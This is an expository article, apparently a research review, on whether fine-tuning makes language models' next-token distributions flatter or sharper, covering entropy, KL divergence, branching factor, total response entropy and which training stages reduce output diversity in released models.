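# Does fine-tuning flatten or collapse a language model's token distributions?

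## What it means for a token distribution to be flat or sharp

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, and the probabilities over that list at one point in a text make up the next-token distribution. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it follows instructions or does a narrower job. Fine-tuning changes the next-token distribution, but researchers disagree about whether the distribution becomes flatter or sharper.

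The more common view is that fine-tuning concentrates probability on a few tokens. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, call this a widespread belief, though they go on to qualify it. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that models trained to act as assistants have two to five times fewer plausible next tokens at a typical step than models without that training. But Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, found the opposite effect after fine-tuning twelve models to draw random numbers from stated distributions. When asked for a random city or animal, the models spread their probability over more first tokens than before, often ten to a hundred times as many. One might object that such training flattens the whole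 distribution, making senseless tokens more likely along with sensible ones. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found distributions that were too narrow in some cases and too broad in others, depending on the model and the dataset.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues compared models before and after general training as assistants, whereas Baldelli and colleagues started with models that had already had such training and taught them to spread their answers out. The two groups also measured different things, one an average over whole responses and the other a count at the first token. Whether a distribution is too sharp or too flat depends on the target, meaning the distribution the model ought to have. For example, a model that answers "heads" 99 times in 100 when asked to flip a fair coin is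 too sharp, whereas one that gives "Paris" a probability of one half as the capital of France is too flat.

### From scores to probabilities

The network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

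p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

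A system that writes text must then choose one token, add it to the text and run the network again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so it gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "that" comes up about one time in twelve. According to Jurafsky and Martin, greedy text is generic and repetitive, while plain sampling picks too often from the long tail of odd tokens, which are each improbable but together fairly likely.

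Temperature is the usual compromise. It is a positive number τ that divides every logit before the softmax:

p_τ(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_w exp(z_w / τ)

A temperature τ below 1 widens the gaps between the logits and sharpens the distribution. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps, and as τ grows, the probabilities become nearly equal. The ranking of the tokens never changes, because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order.

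Some systems also remove the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches at least 90%, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the four-token example, this drops the token "that". Yang and colleagues computed their figures after this kind of truncation, while Baldelli and colleagues sampled without it, which is another reason not to compare their numbers directly.

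### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each position in a document, the model outputs a distribution over the next token, and training slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, −log p(the token that actually came next). In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reserve the term "base model" for a model that has been pretrained but has had no alignment training. Many papers use the term more loosely. Baldelli and colleagues, for example, write "Base" for the models they began with, most of which have "Instruct" or "it" (instruction-tuned) in their names or come from families released as assistants. "Starting checkpoint" is the safer name for a model before the fine-tuning under study.

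Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but the data are prompts paired with good responses, which the model learns to predict token by token. Each observed token is a hard target, which assigns probability 1 to that token and 0 to every other. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, object that the observed token is rarely the only valid one, since a prompt usually allows several phrasings or lines of reasoning. A soft target instead gives a probability to each valid option. If the prompt asks for a die roll, the soft target gives each face a probability of one sixth. A hard target records only the result of a single roll, say 4, so the training data must include many rolls to show that the die is fair.

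In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these judgments and then adjust the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the judged pairs.

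Reinforcement learning also works without human judgments when a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code. The model generates its own answers, and the update makes the tokens of successful answers more probable. There is no reference text, so nothing in the data determines how widely the model should spread its probability over several correct answers. The division into stages varies. Sharma (2026), in *The Post-Training Frontier*, adds a stage between pretraining and SFT, called mid-training, which uses more targeted domains. Usage of "aligned" also varies. Jurafsky and Martin use "alignment" for the preference stage in their 2026 draft, whereas Yang and colleagues call a model aligned if it has had instruction tuning, RLHF or both.

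### Entropy and the effective number of choices

The surprise of an event with probability p is −log p: zero for a certainty, large for something improbable. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution when the events come from that same distribution:

H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest, at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. "Flatter" means higher entropy, and "sharper" means lower entropy.

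For the four tokens above, the terms are 0.36 for "all", 0.37 for "the", 0.28 for "your" and 0.20 for "that", which makes 1.21 nats. Few people have a feel for nats, so researchers often report exp(H), the effective number of choices. It is the number of faces on a fair die that would be exactly as unpredictable. Here exp(1.21) is about 3.4: the distribution has four options but is only as uncertain as an even choice among 3.4. Applied to the same logits at the temperatures in Jurafsky and Martin's example, the formula gives these values:

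| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (nats) | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.38 | 3.99 |

Skobelev and colleagues compute "effective choices" differently, as the inverse of the probability that two independent draws coincide, 1/Σ p(v)². At temperature 1 this gives 3.0, while exp(H) gives 3.4, because squaring makes rare tokens count for less. Either measure is reasonable, but figures computed with different measures are not directly comparable.

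The effective number of choices also helps predict whether a small reward will sharpen or flatten a distribution. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a slight increase in one token's logit raises entropy if the token's probability is below exp(−H) and lowers it if the probability is above. That threshold is 1 divided by the effective number, or 0.30 at temperature 1, so rewarding "all" or "the" sharpens the distribution, and rewarding "your" or "that" flattens it. Because a model samples its likelier tokens more often, one would expect rewards to fall mostly on those and reinforcement learning to usually sharpen the distribution, though the rule doesn't guarantee this.

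### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and perplexity

Entropy involves one distribution. To ask whether a model is right takes two: the target p and the model's distribution q. Cross-entropy is the average surprise when events come from p but the probabilities come from q:

H(p, q) = −Σ_v p(v) log q(v)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much of that surprise is the model's fault:

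KL(p, q) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Writing the logarithm of the ratio as log p(v) − log q(v) and summing the two parts separately gives the identity on which much of the later argument rests:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p, q)

Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the target plus the KL divergence from the target to the model. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's distribution q equals the target p, so cross-entropy can't be lower than the entropy of the target. For a fair coin, the lowest possible average surprise is log 2, and a model with a higher average has the wrong distribution. Skobelev and colleagues therefore describe KL divergence as excess cross-entropy.

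The order of the arguments matters. KL(p, q) becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to a token that the target produces regularly, but it increases much less when the model gives a little probability to tokens that the target never produces.

Training cannot change the target's entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy loss means lowering the KL divergence. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) starts from this equivalence, which also explains how hard targets can teach a spread-out distribution. Each example pushes the model toward certainty, but different examples push it toward different tokens. If "all" follows the prompt in 44% of the training examples, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44.

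Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy as measured on actual text. For a text of T tokens t_1, …, t_T it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ_i log q(t_i | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the actual tokens a probability of one in ten, as a geometric average, which is the probability of each face of a fair ten-sided die. Held-out perplexity is measured on text that the developers kept out of training, such as the 546 domains of English and code in the Paloma suite of Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*. The measurement doesn't require knowing the true distribution p of human writing, because the text is a sample from it. But nobody knows the entropy of the text, so a single perplexity figure cannot be split into the unavoidable part and the model's error. When two models with the same vocabulary process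 the same text, the unavoidable part is the same for both, so the difference in their cross-entropies is the difference in their KL divergences, apart from sampling noise.

Some authors also use "perplexity" to mean the exponentiated entropy of a model's own output, as Cheng and colleagues do with "generation perplexity". That quantity measures how widely the model spreads its probability and doesn't involve any real text.

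### What token entropy does not measure

Entropy at one token can change without a corresponding change in the model's fit to real text, the diversity of its whole answers, or its calibration. Discussions of fine-tuning often use it as a proxy for these three properties.

The flatness of a distribution doesn't determine how well it fits the data. Suppose that the true continuations of "So long and thanks for" follow the probabilities in the table at temperature 1. Model A has exactly these probabilities. Model B has the same four numbers in reverse order, giving 0.08 to "all", 0.15 to "the", 0.33 to "your" and 0.44 to "that". Both have an entropy of 1.21 nats and 3.4 effective choices, and they would score the same on any measure of flatness. Model A's cross-entropy on real continuations is also 1.21, the lowest possible value. Model B's is 1.97, which exceeds the minimum by a KL divergence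 of 0.76 nats and corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2. A model that gave each token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, so Model B predicts worse than a uniform guess.

Changing the temperature can't fix B either. Lowering it puts more probability on the wrong token, and raising it lowers B's perplexity toward 4 but never below. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives the general reason: unlike the probability of the correct token, entropy is a property of the whole distribution and doesn't depend on which token is correct.

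Whole answers can vary even when the average token barely does, because the choices along the way accumulate. Suppose a model replies to "name a random city" with a twenty-token sentence in which nineteen tokens are fixed and one is an even choice among ten single-token cities. Its average entropy per token is log 10 divided by 20, or 0.12 nats, which makes 1.1 effective choices per step. That is nearly deterministic, yet the model gives ten different answers. Suppose a second model always names Tokyo but chooses evenly between two synonyms at each of five positions. It can produce 32 different sentences, and its total entropy is higher than the first model's (3.5 nats against 2.3), but it has no diversity for a user who wanted a random city. Yang and colleagues note that the expected token entropies along a response add up to the entropy of the whole response. But this entropy treats every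 distinct string as a different outcome, so whether two strings amount to the same answer has to be judged separately.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions in real models. When Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with soft targets, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 29 to 86 on their random-choice prompts, while the share of distinct answers among repeated samples fell from 36% to 19%. The two measures rose together in most of their other models, but this exception shows that one can't be treated as a proxy for the other.

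Calibration has two senses. Distributional calibration is agreement between the model's output probabilities and an intended distribution of outputs: for a prompt x and every possible answer y, the probability q(y | x) should equal the intended p(y | x). A distributionally calibrated model asked for a fair coin flip returns heads half the time. Confidence calibration concerns questions that have a right answer. It is agreement between the model's confidence, whether stated in words or computed from its probabilities, and how often it is right:

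P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every level c

If a model's confidence is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model can have this kind of calibration without the distributional kind, and vice versa. For example, it may judge accurately how reliable its answers about history are, yet still produce heads nine times in ten when asked to flip a fair coin. Another model may sample random numbers from the right distribution but be far too confident about the dates of battles. Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" only in the distributional sense.

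Skobelev and colleagues use "calibrated" in a weaker sense. They call a model's diversity calibrated when two draws from the model match as often as two draws from the target do. They call more frequent matches mode collapse and less frequent matches over-dispersion. Model B passes this test because reversing the probabilities doesn't change the sum of their squares. The test can therefore show whether a model repeats itself too much, but it can't detect a model that repeats itself at the right rate while favouring the wrong outputs.

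### Three readings of a changed distribution

Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities for the four tokens, which were 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The distribution may sharpen, for example to 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, or flatten, for example to 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23. Probability may also move to different tokens without changing the entropy, in the extreme case reversing their order to match Model B's. Fine-tuning usually combines this movement with sharpening or flattening, and the change in entropy measures only the net change in spread.

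Whether any of the three is good or bad depends on the target distribution. The sharpening above adds 0.11 nats of KL divergence if the original distribution was the right one, but removes an error of 0.08 nats if the sharper one was.

Temperature gives a practical way to tell a pure change of sharpness from a movement of probability. The sharpened distribution in this example is the original at temperature 0.5, which is equivalent to doubling every logit. Sampling the fine-tuned model at temperature 2 therefore restores the original probabilities exactly. Sampling at temperature 0.1 does the same for the flattened distribution. If fine-tuning has changed how the tokens rank by probability, no temperature restores the original distribution.

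## Comparing base and aligned models by branching factor and total entropy

Developers often publish both a base version and an aligned version of a language model. Comparing the two is the most direct way to see how training as an assistant changes the next-token distribution. The aligned version usually has much lower entropy per token. It is harder to tell whether the entropy of the whole response is also lower, because the two versions often write responses of different lengths.

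### The branching factor

Text generation resembles a walk through a tree in which each possible next token is a branch. Yang and colleagues measured entropy per token by the branching factor (BF), the effective number of branches at a typical step. If H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution at step t of a response with N tokens, then

BF = exp( E[ (1/N) Σ_t H_t ] )

where E denotes the average over responses sampled from the model. This is the effective number of choices, exp(H), with the entropy averaged over whole responses. Being an average, BF doesn't record where the choices occur. Two successive even choices between two tokens give a BF of 2, and so does one even choice among four tokens followed by a step with no choice at all.

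A model can produce far too many responses to list, so Yang and colleagues estimated BF from samples. They drew responses at temperature 1 with top-p truncation at 0.9 and computed entropies from the truncated distributions. For short responses, they calculated H_t exactly by summing over the vocabulary at each step. For long ones, they averaged −log p over the sampled tokens. This works because −log p for a sampled token equals, on average, the entropy of the distribution it came from. Individual tokens deviate from that average, but the deviations at different steps are uncorrelated, so they tend to cancel as the response gets longer. In their tests, the estimate stabilized within about 20 tokens.

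The estimates are still somewhat too low, because a small sample misses rare continuations with high entropy. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of sampled responses from 4 to 64, the estimate kept rising. BF also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, since longer tokens tend to give a smaller BF. Only the ratio between two versions of a model that share a vocabulary is "token-invariant", although *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes the same work as a chapter, applies that term to BF itself. The ratio is also less sensitive to the sampling bias, so it is more reliable than either BF estimate alone.

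### How much lower it is in aligned models

Yang and colleagues worked mainly with Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models in several sizes, and checked their results on OLMo-2 and Qwen3-4B. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions, continued stories from a plot, wrote news articles from headlines, wrote text while avoiding forbidden words, and continued random strings of tokens. The two- to fivefold reduction already mentioned is the overall figure, but the gap was widest near the start of a response, where BF was about 12 in base models and 1.2 in aligned ones. The ratio of base to aligned BF was highest for the random strings task, at about ten, and OLMo-2 had the smallest ratio of the models tested.

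For the Llama models, they also compared the effect of alignment with the effects of model size, model generation, and the amount of detail in the prompt. They varied one factor at a time and measured the average change in BF. Alignment accounted for roughly 80% of the combined effect across tasks. More detail in the prompt did not reliably lower BF, and in the task with forbidden words, adding constraints raised it.

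BF also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and aligned models. It fell even when the models were continuing random strings, so the decline does not occur only because a story or an argument rules out more continuations as it proceeds. To isolate the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the context with random tokens that the model had not produced, then let the model continue. BF jumped at the point of replacement, then generally declined again as the model added its own tokens. They conclude that conditioning on its own output narrows a model's distribution whether or not it is aligned, while alignment lowers BF and makes its early decline steeper.

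Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the opposite trend. The entropy of base models at each step rose as they generated up to 1,024 tokens continuing encyclopedia articles, stories and code. Both studies included Llama-2 and Llama-3, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. Truncation is a more likely explanation. Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, which occasionally yields a rare token that leads the model into errors, and those errors accumulate. Top-p truncation removes most such tokens. The random-token experiment fits this explanation, since unexpected text in the context also raised the entropy of what followed. The decline in BF therefore applies to text generated with truncation, which most deployed systems use, and may not hold for a model's full distribution.

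### Why samples from an aligned model resemble one another

If a model has only 1.2 effective choices at each of its first steps, most samples will begin in much the same way. Since each token depends on the ones before it, similar openings lead to similar continuations. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes responses more alike without rebuilding the base model's distributions. They hypothesize that the base model can already produce low-entropy responses of the kind an assistant gives, but seldom starts one. Training would make certain opening words, such as "Sure", more probable, and the rest of the response would follow from what the base model had already learned.

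In a test of this idea, a small aligned model interrupted a large base model. The base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote most of each response, but wherever its most probable token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word instead. Most of these interventions came early, and the branching factor fell substantially, though more slowly on exam questions than on general instructions. So a few words are enough to move a base model into a narrow range of continuations. This does not show that alignment training works only this way. The procedure removes choices where the base model is most uncertain, and training may also have sharpened later distributions that would stay sharp without the stylistic opening.

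A low BF should also make a model less sensitive to its sampling settings, because raising the temperature brings in few alternatives. On science and mathematics questions, moving from temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.9 to plain sampling at temperature 1 cut the accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the aligned version dropped only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The contrast was weaker in a smaller model, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost a fifth of its accuracy and its base model lost nearly a third. Yang and colleagues report that aligned models typically lose less than 10%, which fits the large model much better than the small one.

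BF does not account for all the variation between samples either, because model size also matters. Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied when they repeatedly resampled the answers. Two reasoning models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both had a BF of 1.23, but the standard deviation for single answers was 27.1 in the smaller model and 14.3 in the larger. Among models of the same size, those with lower BF varied less.

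### How response length confounds the comparison

Cheng and colleagues object that such comparisons neglect response length. Length can distort an average over tokens even when two models have identical distributions at every position. Suppose entropy is 2 nats at each of the first 50 tokens and 0.5 nats at every later one. A model that stops after 50 tokens averages 2 nats, which gives a BF of 7.4. A model that continues to 200 tokens averages 0.875 nats, which gives a BF of 2.4. The BFs differ threefold only because the longer response includes more of the predictable later tokens.

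The averaging method also affects the result. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model that writes short and long essays equally often. Short essays have 2 words, each chosen uniformly from 100 options, and long essays have 10 words, each chosen uniformly from 2. BF weights every essay equally, which yields about 14 choices per word. Generation perplexity, their alternative, divides the total entropy by the average length before exponentiating. This weights every word equally, and since most words are in long essays, the result is about 4.

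Length alone can't explain the results of Yang and colleagues, however, because they found a tenfold gap at early positions, where both versions have written the same number of tokens. Longer responses could account for part of the gap only in an average over the whole response.

The stronger part of the objection is that an average per token doesn't account for response length. Longer responses involve more choices, so the number of different responses a model can give may stay the same or grow while the number of options at each step shrinks.

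### Canopy Entropy

Cheng and colleagues propose measuring the entropy of the entire response, including its length. They call it Canopy Entropy, after the crown of the tree of possible responses. For a prompt X, a response Y and its length N, it is the joint entropy of length and text:

CE = H(N, Y | X) = E[ Σ_t H_t ]

Here the options at each step include the token that ends the response, so H_t covers uncertainty about whether to stop as well as about which word comes next. The second equality is the chain rule, the additivity of token entropies described earlier. To estimate CE, one samples many responses, adds up the entropies along each, and averages the totals. The formula for CE, unlike the one for BF, does not divide by N.

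An aligned model can have a much lower BF than its base model but slightly higher total entropy. Suppose a base model always writes 10 tokens and chooses evenly among 8 options at each step. Its BF is 8, and its total entropy is 10 × log 8, or 20.8 nats. Suppose the aligned version writes either 20 or 40 tokens with equal probability and chooses evenly between 2 options at each step. Its average length is 30, so the token choices contribute 30 × log 2, which is also 20.8 nats. The choice of length adds another log 2, for a total entropy of 21.5 nats and a BF of about 2.

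Total entropy increases with every additional token that isn't certain, including tokens in padding, so the aligned model in this example doesn't necessarily offer its user more variety. BF can understate the range of long responses and total entropy can overstate it, so interpreting a change in either one requires considering the change in length.

### What happens to total entropy in released models

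Cheng and colleagues applied the measures to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They used 100 prompts for each of four tasks (mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing) and sampled 100 responses per prompt at temperature 1. They restricted sampling to the 100 most probable tokens at each step and stopped each response at 4,000 tokens.

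BF was lower in the instruction-tuned version in all twelve pairings of a model with a task. The reduction ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B on mathematics to 82% for Gemma-3-12B on sentence completion. Total entropy also fell in ten of the twelve. On mathematics, coding and sentence completion it fell for every model, by between 27% and 97%. The two exceptions were both in story writing, and they largely disappeared when Cheng and colleagues changed the set-up:

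| Model, writing stories | BF, base to instruct | Change in total entropy, top 100 tokens | Same, top 5,000 tokens | Same, five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 to 2.11 | +2% | −25% | −80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 to 3.07 | −64% | −51% | −88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 to 2.16 | +29% | +4% | −46% |

The 2% increase for Qwen3-8B is smaller than its standard error, so Gemma-3-12B is the only clear exception. Much as in the worked example, its instruction-tuned version had far fewer options per step than the base version but wrote much longer outputs. Dividing total entropy by the logarithm of generation perplexity gives an average length of about 330 tokens for the base version and 1,120 for the instruction-tuned one.

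With the 5,000 most probable tokens available instead of 100, the increase shrank to 4%, with a standard error of 7 points. The 100-token limit had cut off more of the base version's long tail than of the sharper version's, making the base version appear less varied than it was.

The aligned models' responses were longer partly because base models often did not write a story. They treated the prompt as an unfinished text, added a sentence and stopped. When one prompt asked for a creative solution to a student's problem, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B just added another question about what she should do. Cheng and colleagues call such cases "completion traps". The base version's total entropy was low partly because it was doing a different and shorter task.

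Five worked examples in the prompt should make the task clear, and with them total entropy fell from the base to the instruction-tuned model in all twelve pairings. However, base models frequently invented more questions and answers after answering, which inflated their total, while the short example stories led the instruction-tuned models to write less. The direction of the result is fairly secure outside story writing, since it is the same in all three set-ups. The size of the drop is less certain because in each set-up it depends heavily on when the base model stops.

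### Does fine-tuning make the remaining entropy more useful?

Cheng and colleagues accept that fine-tuning reduces entropy per token, but argue that it also distributes the remaining entropy better. They offer two findings in support. First, in base models, longer responses to the same prompt usually had less entropy per token, but after fine-tuning the correlation between length and entropy per token rose in eleven of the twelve pairings. It rose from −0.41 to 0.61 for Qwen3-8B on coding, but only from −0.17 to about zero for Gemma-3-12B on stories. With five examples in the prompt, the correlation rose in nine of the twelve pairings.

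They take this to mean that long responses from fine-tuned models stay informative instead of becoming redundant. That goes a little beyond the measurement, because token entropy does not distinguish different ideas from different phrasings.

Their second finding addresses this gap by comparing entropy with differences in meaning. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and took the average distance between responses to the same prompt as their semantic diversity. They then fitted a regression to 2,400 observations, one for each combination of task, prompt and model. In outline, it is

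logit(D) = 0.688 R − 0.325 F + 1.323 R·F + other terms

where D is the expected semantic diversity, R is the entropy per token in standard deviations from its mean, and F is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a base model. The logit of D is log(D / (1 − D)), and the other terms adjust for response length, task, prompt and model family.

The coefficient on R is 0.688 for base models and 0.688 + 1.323 = 2.011 for fine-tuned ones, nearly three times as large. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplies the odds D / (1 − D) by 2.0 in a base model and by 7.5 in a fine-tuned one. The coefficient was also larger for fine-tuned models when Cheng and colleagues used other embeddings, other measures of diversity and five examples in the prompt, though the ratio varied from 1.7 to 5.2. The lowest ratio came from a check that used a language model instead of embeddings to judge which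 responses were equivalent.

Despite the steeper slope, the term −0.325 F means that a fine-tuned model's responses are less diverse than a base model's at the average entropy. Leaving aside the adjustments for length, the fine-tuned model's responses are more diverse only if both models have an entropy at least a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean. The fine-tuned models in the experiment mostly had below-average entropy, so the regression is compatible with their responses being less diverse overall.

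The fine-tuned models' steeper slope may also arise because they mostly have low entropy per token, while base models mostly have high entropy. If semantic diversity rises quickly at first and then levels off as entropy increases, a straight line fitted to the low range will be steeper than one fitted to the high range, even if fine-tuning doesn't change the relationship. The logit allows for some levelling off, but the regression has no separate term for curvature in R, and Cheng and colleagues describe their framework as descriptive rather than causal.

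### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies found a lower BF after alignment, and Cheng and colleagues describe their reductions as broadly comparable to those of Yang and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues also found that total entropy, which Yang and colleagues didn't report, fell in most cases. The two groups disagree about what a lower BF implies. Cheng and colleagues are right that it does not by itself prove that a model has fewer responses to give, but their own figures suggest that aligned models usually do have fewer for mathematics, coding and sentence completion. For story writing, the question remains open, and the answer seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

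Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, attribute much of the apparent loss of diversity after alignment to the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful content and to longer answers that combine information from several base-model responses. Suppose a base model suggests one of five cold remedies each time, and an aligned model lists all five every time. The aligned model's samples are nearly identical, but a user who asks only once learns more from it. A user who wants many different stories doesn't get this benefit, because one story can't stand in for the others.

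The base model may also be the wrong standard. Cao and colleagues compared the entropy of base models' own text with their average log loss on human text. The two should match if a model's text is as varied as its predictions imply human text is. The entropy was too high, so some sharpening would have corrected it. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, but made it too low in the largest models. It also made the models fit human text worse.

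### What the comparisons cannot attribute to SFT

None of these differences between published versions can be attributed to SFT alone, because an aligned model has usually also gone through preference training or reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues point out that most developers do not publish intermediate checkpoints, and that many now alternate between methods instead of completing one before starting the next. Separating the effects of the stages requires models whose developers saved a checkpoint after each one.

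Base models are also an uncertain baseline, because some may have narrowed before instruction tuning. On mathematics, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a branching factor of only 1.23, which fell to 1.16 after instruction tuning, while the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B were at about 5. Qwen's developers may have included many worked solutions late in pretraining. If so, the drop is small because much of the narrowing had already happened, and it is weak evidence of how strongly instruction tuning sharpens a model.

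The prompt format is also a confounder. Aligned models normally receive a prompt inside a chat template, which marks who is speaking and where the reply should start, whereas base models usually receive plain text. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of five instruction-tuned models fixed and changed only the template. Across nine tasks, the full template gave less diverse responses than a plain instruction in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories from one collection, the average semantic distance between responses was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The template also lowered token entropy early in the response.

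The template presumably has this effect because it appeared throughout the models' training as assistants, so the effect is still, in a sense, a product of fine-tuning. But comparing an aligned model in its template with a base model on plain text measures the change in weights and the change in format together. Separating them would require testing both models with and without the template. Even then, the result would reflect everything the developer did between the two checkpoints, of which SFT is only one part.

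## Which training stage reduces diversity

A model may lose diversity during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training or reinforcement learning. The branching-factor comparisons of Yang and colleagues could not separate the effects of these stages. The Allen Institute for AI published a checkpoint after each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models. In one version of Olmo 3, SFT caused almost all of the loss. In another, a first round of SFT reduced diversity, a second round restored part of it, and preference training then removed a large share. A stage's effect therefore seems to depend on its data and starting model as well as its method.

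### Early attempts to separate the stages

Many people first blamed RLHF for reducing diversity, after users noticed that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, gave more confident and less varied outputs than its base model. OpenAI later revealed that it had instead fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples. The forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* recounts the mix-up and compares the model with text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF. It concludes that RLHF does not appear to cause more mode collapse than the other fine-tuning method.

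O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity after each step of a controlled training pipeline. They distinguished the diversity of a model's token-level predictions from that of its outputs and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently, so which stage reduces diversity can depend on which kind is measured.

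*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared the outputs of SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, on summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions. For each of 500 inputs, the researchers sampled 16 outputs at temperature 1 and measured how much they differed in wording, meaning and logical content. The RLHF outputs for each input were substantially less diverse than the SFT outputs. The researchers also pooled one output from each input to see whether a model writes similar text whatever the question, and on some measures RLHF reduced that diversity too. However, the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs. The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't measure any diversity that SFT had already removed.

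### Three training paths from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. All descend from one base model by three paths:

- **Think** learns to reason at length before answering. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
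- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT starts from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then has its own DPO stage and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six variants, which differ in what they reward and how long they train.

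The 15 tasks cover summarization, code, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, and compared only the final answers, without any reasoning. Their main measure is semantic diversity, again computed from the distances between embeddings. They also measured the variety of word sequences, the logical relations between answers, and the Vendi score, which is the effective number of dissimilar answers. The Vendi score resembles exp(H) but treats answers with similar embeddings as partly the same.

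The table gives the semantic diversity left after each stage, as a share of the base model's and averaged over the tasks:

| Checkpoint | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

SFT on reasoning traces removed 62% of the base model's diversity, leaving the Think model at 38%. The Instruct model started from that Think model, and its broader instruction SFT raised diversity by 24 points, to 62% of the base model's level. On the median task, this stage recovered 40% of the diversity that the reasoning traces had removed, but on IFEval and WildBench the Instruct model was less diverse after SFT than the Think model. SFT therefore doesn't always narrow a model's answers, since the same method with the same loss function first reduced diversity and then increased it.

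DPO then lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points and Think's by only 4. Think had less diversity left, but this can't fully explain the gap, because DPO removed 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity and about 11% of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little effect when a model's preferred and rejected responses are already similar. They did not test this, and the two DPO datasets also differed.

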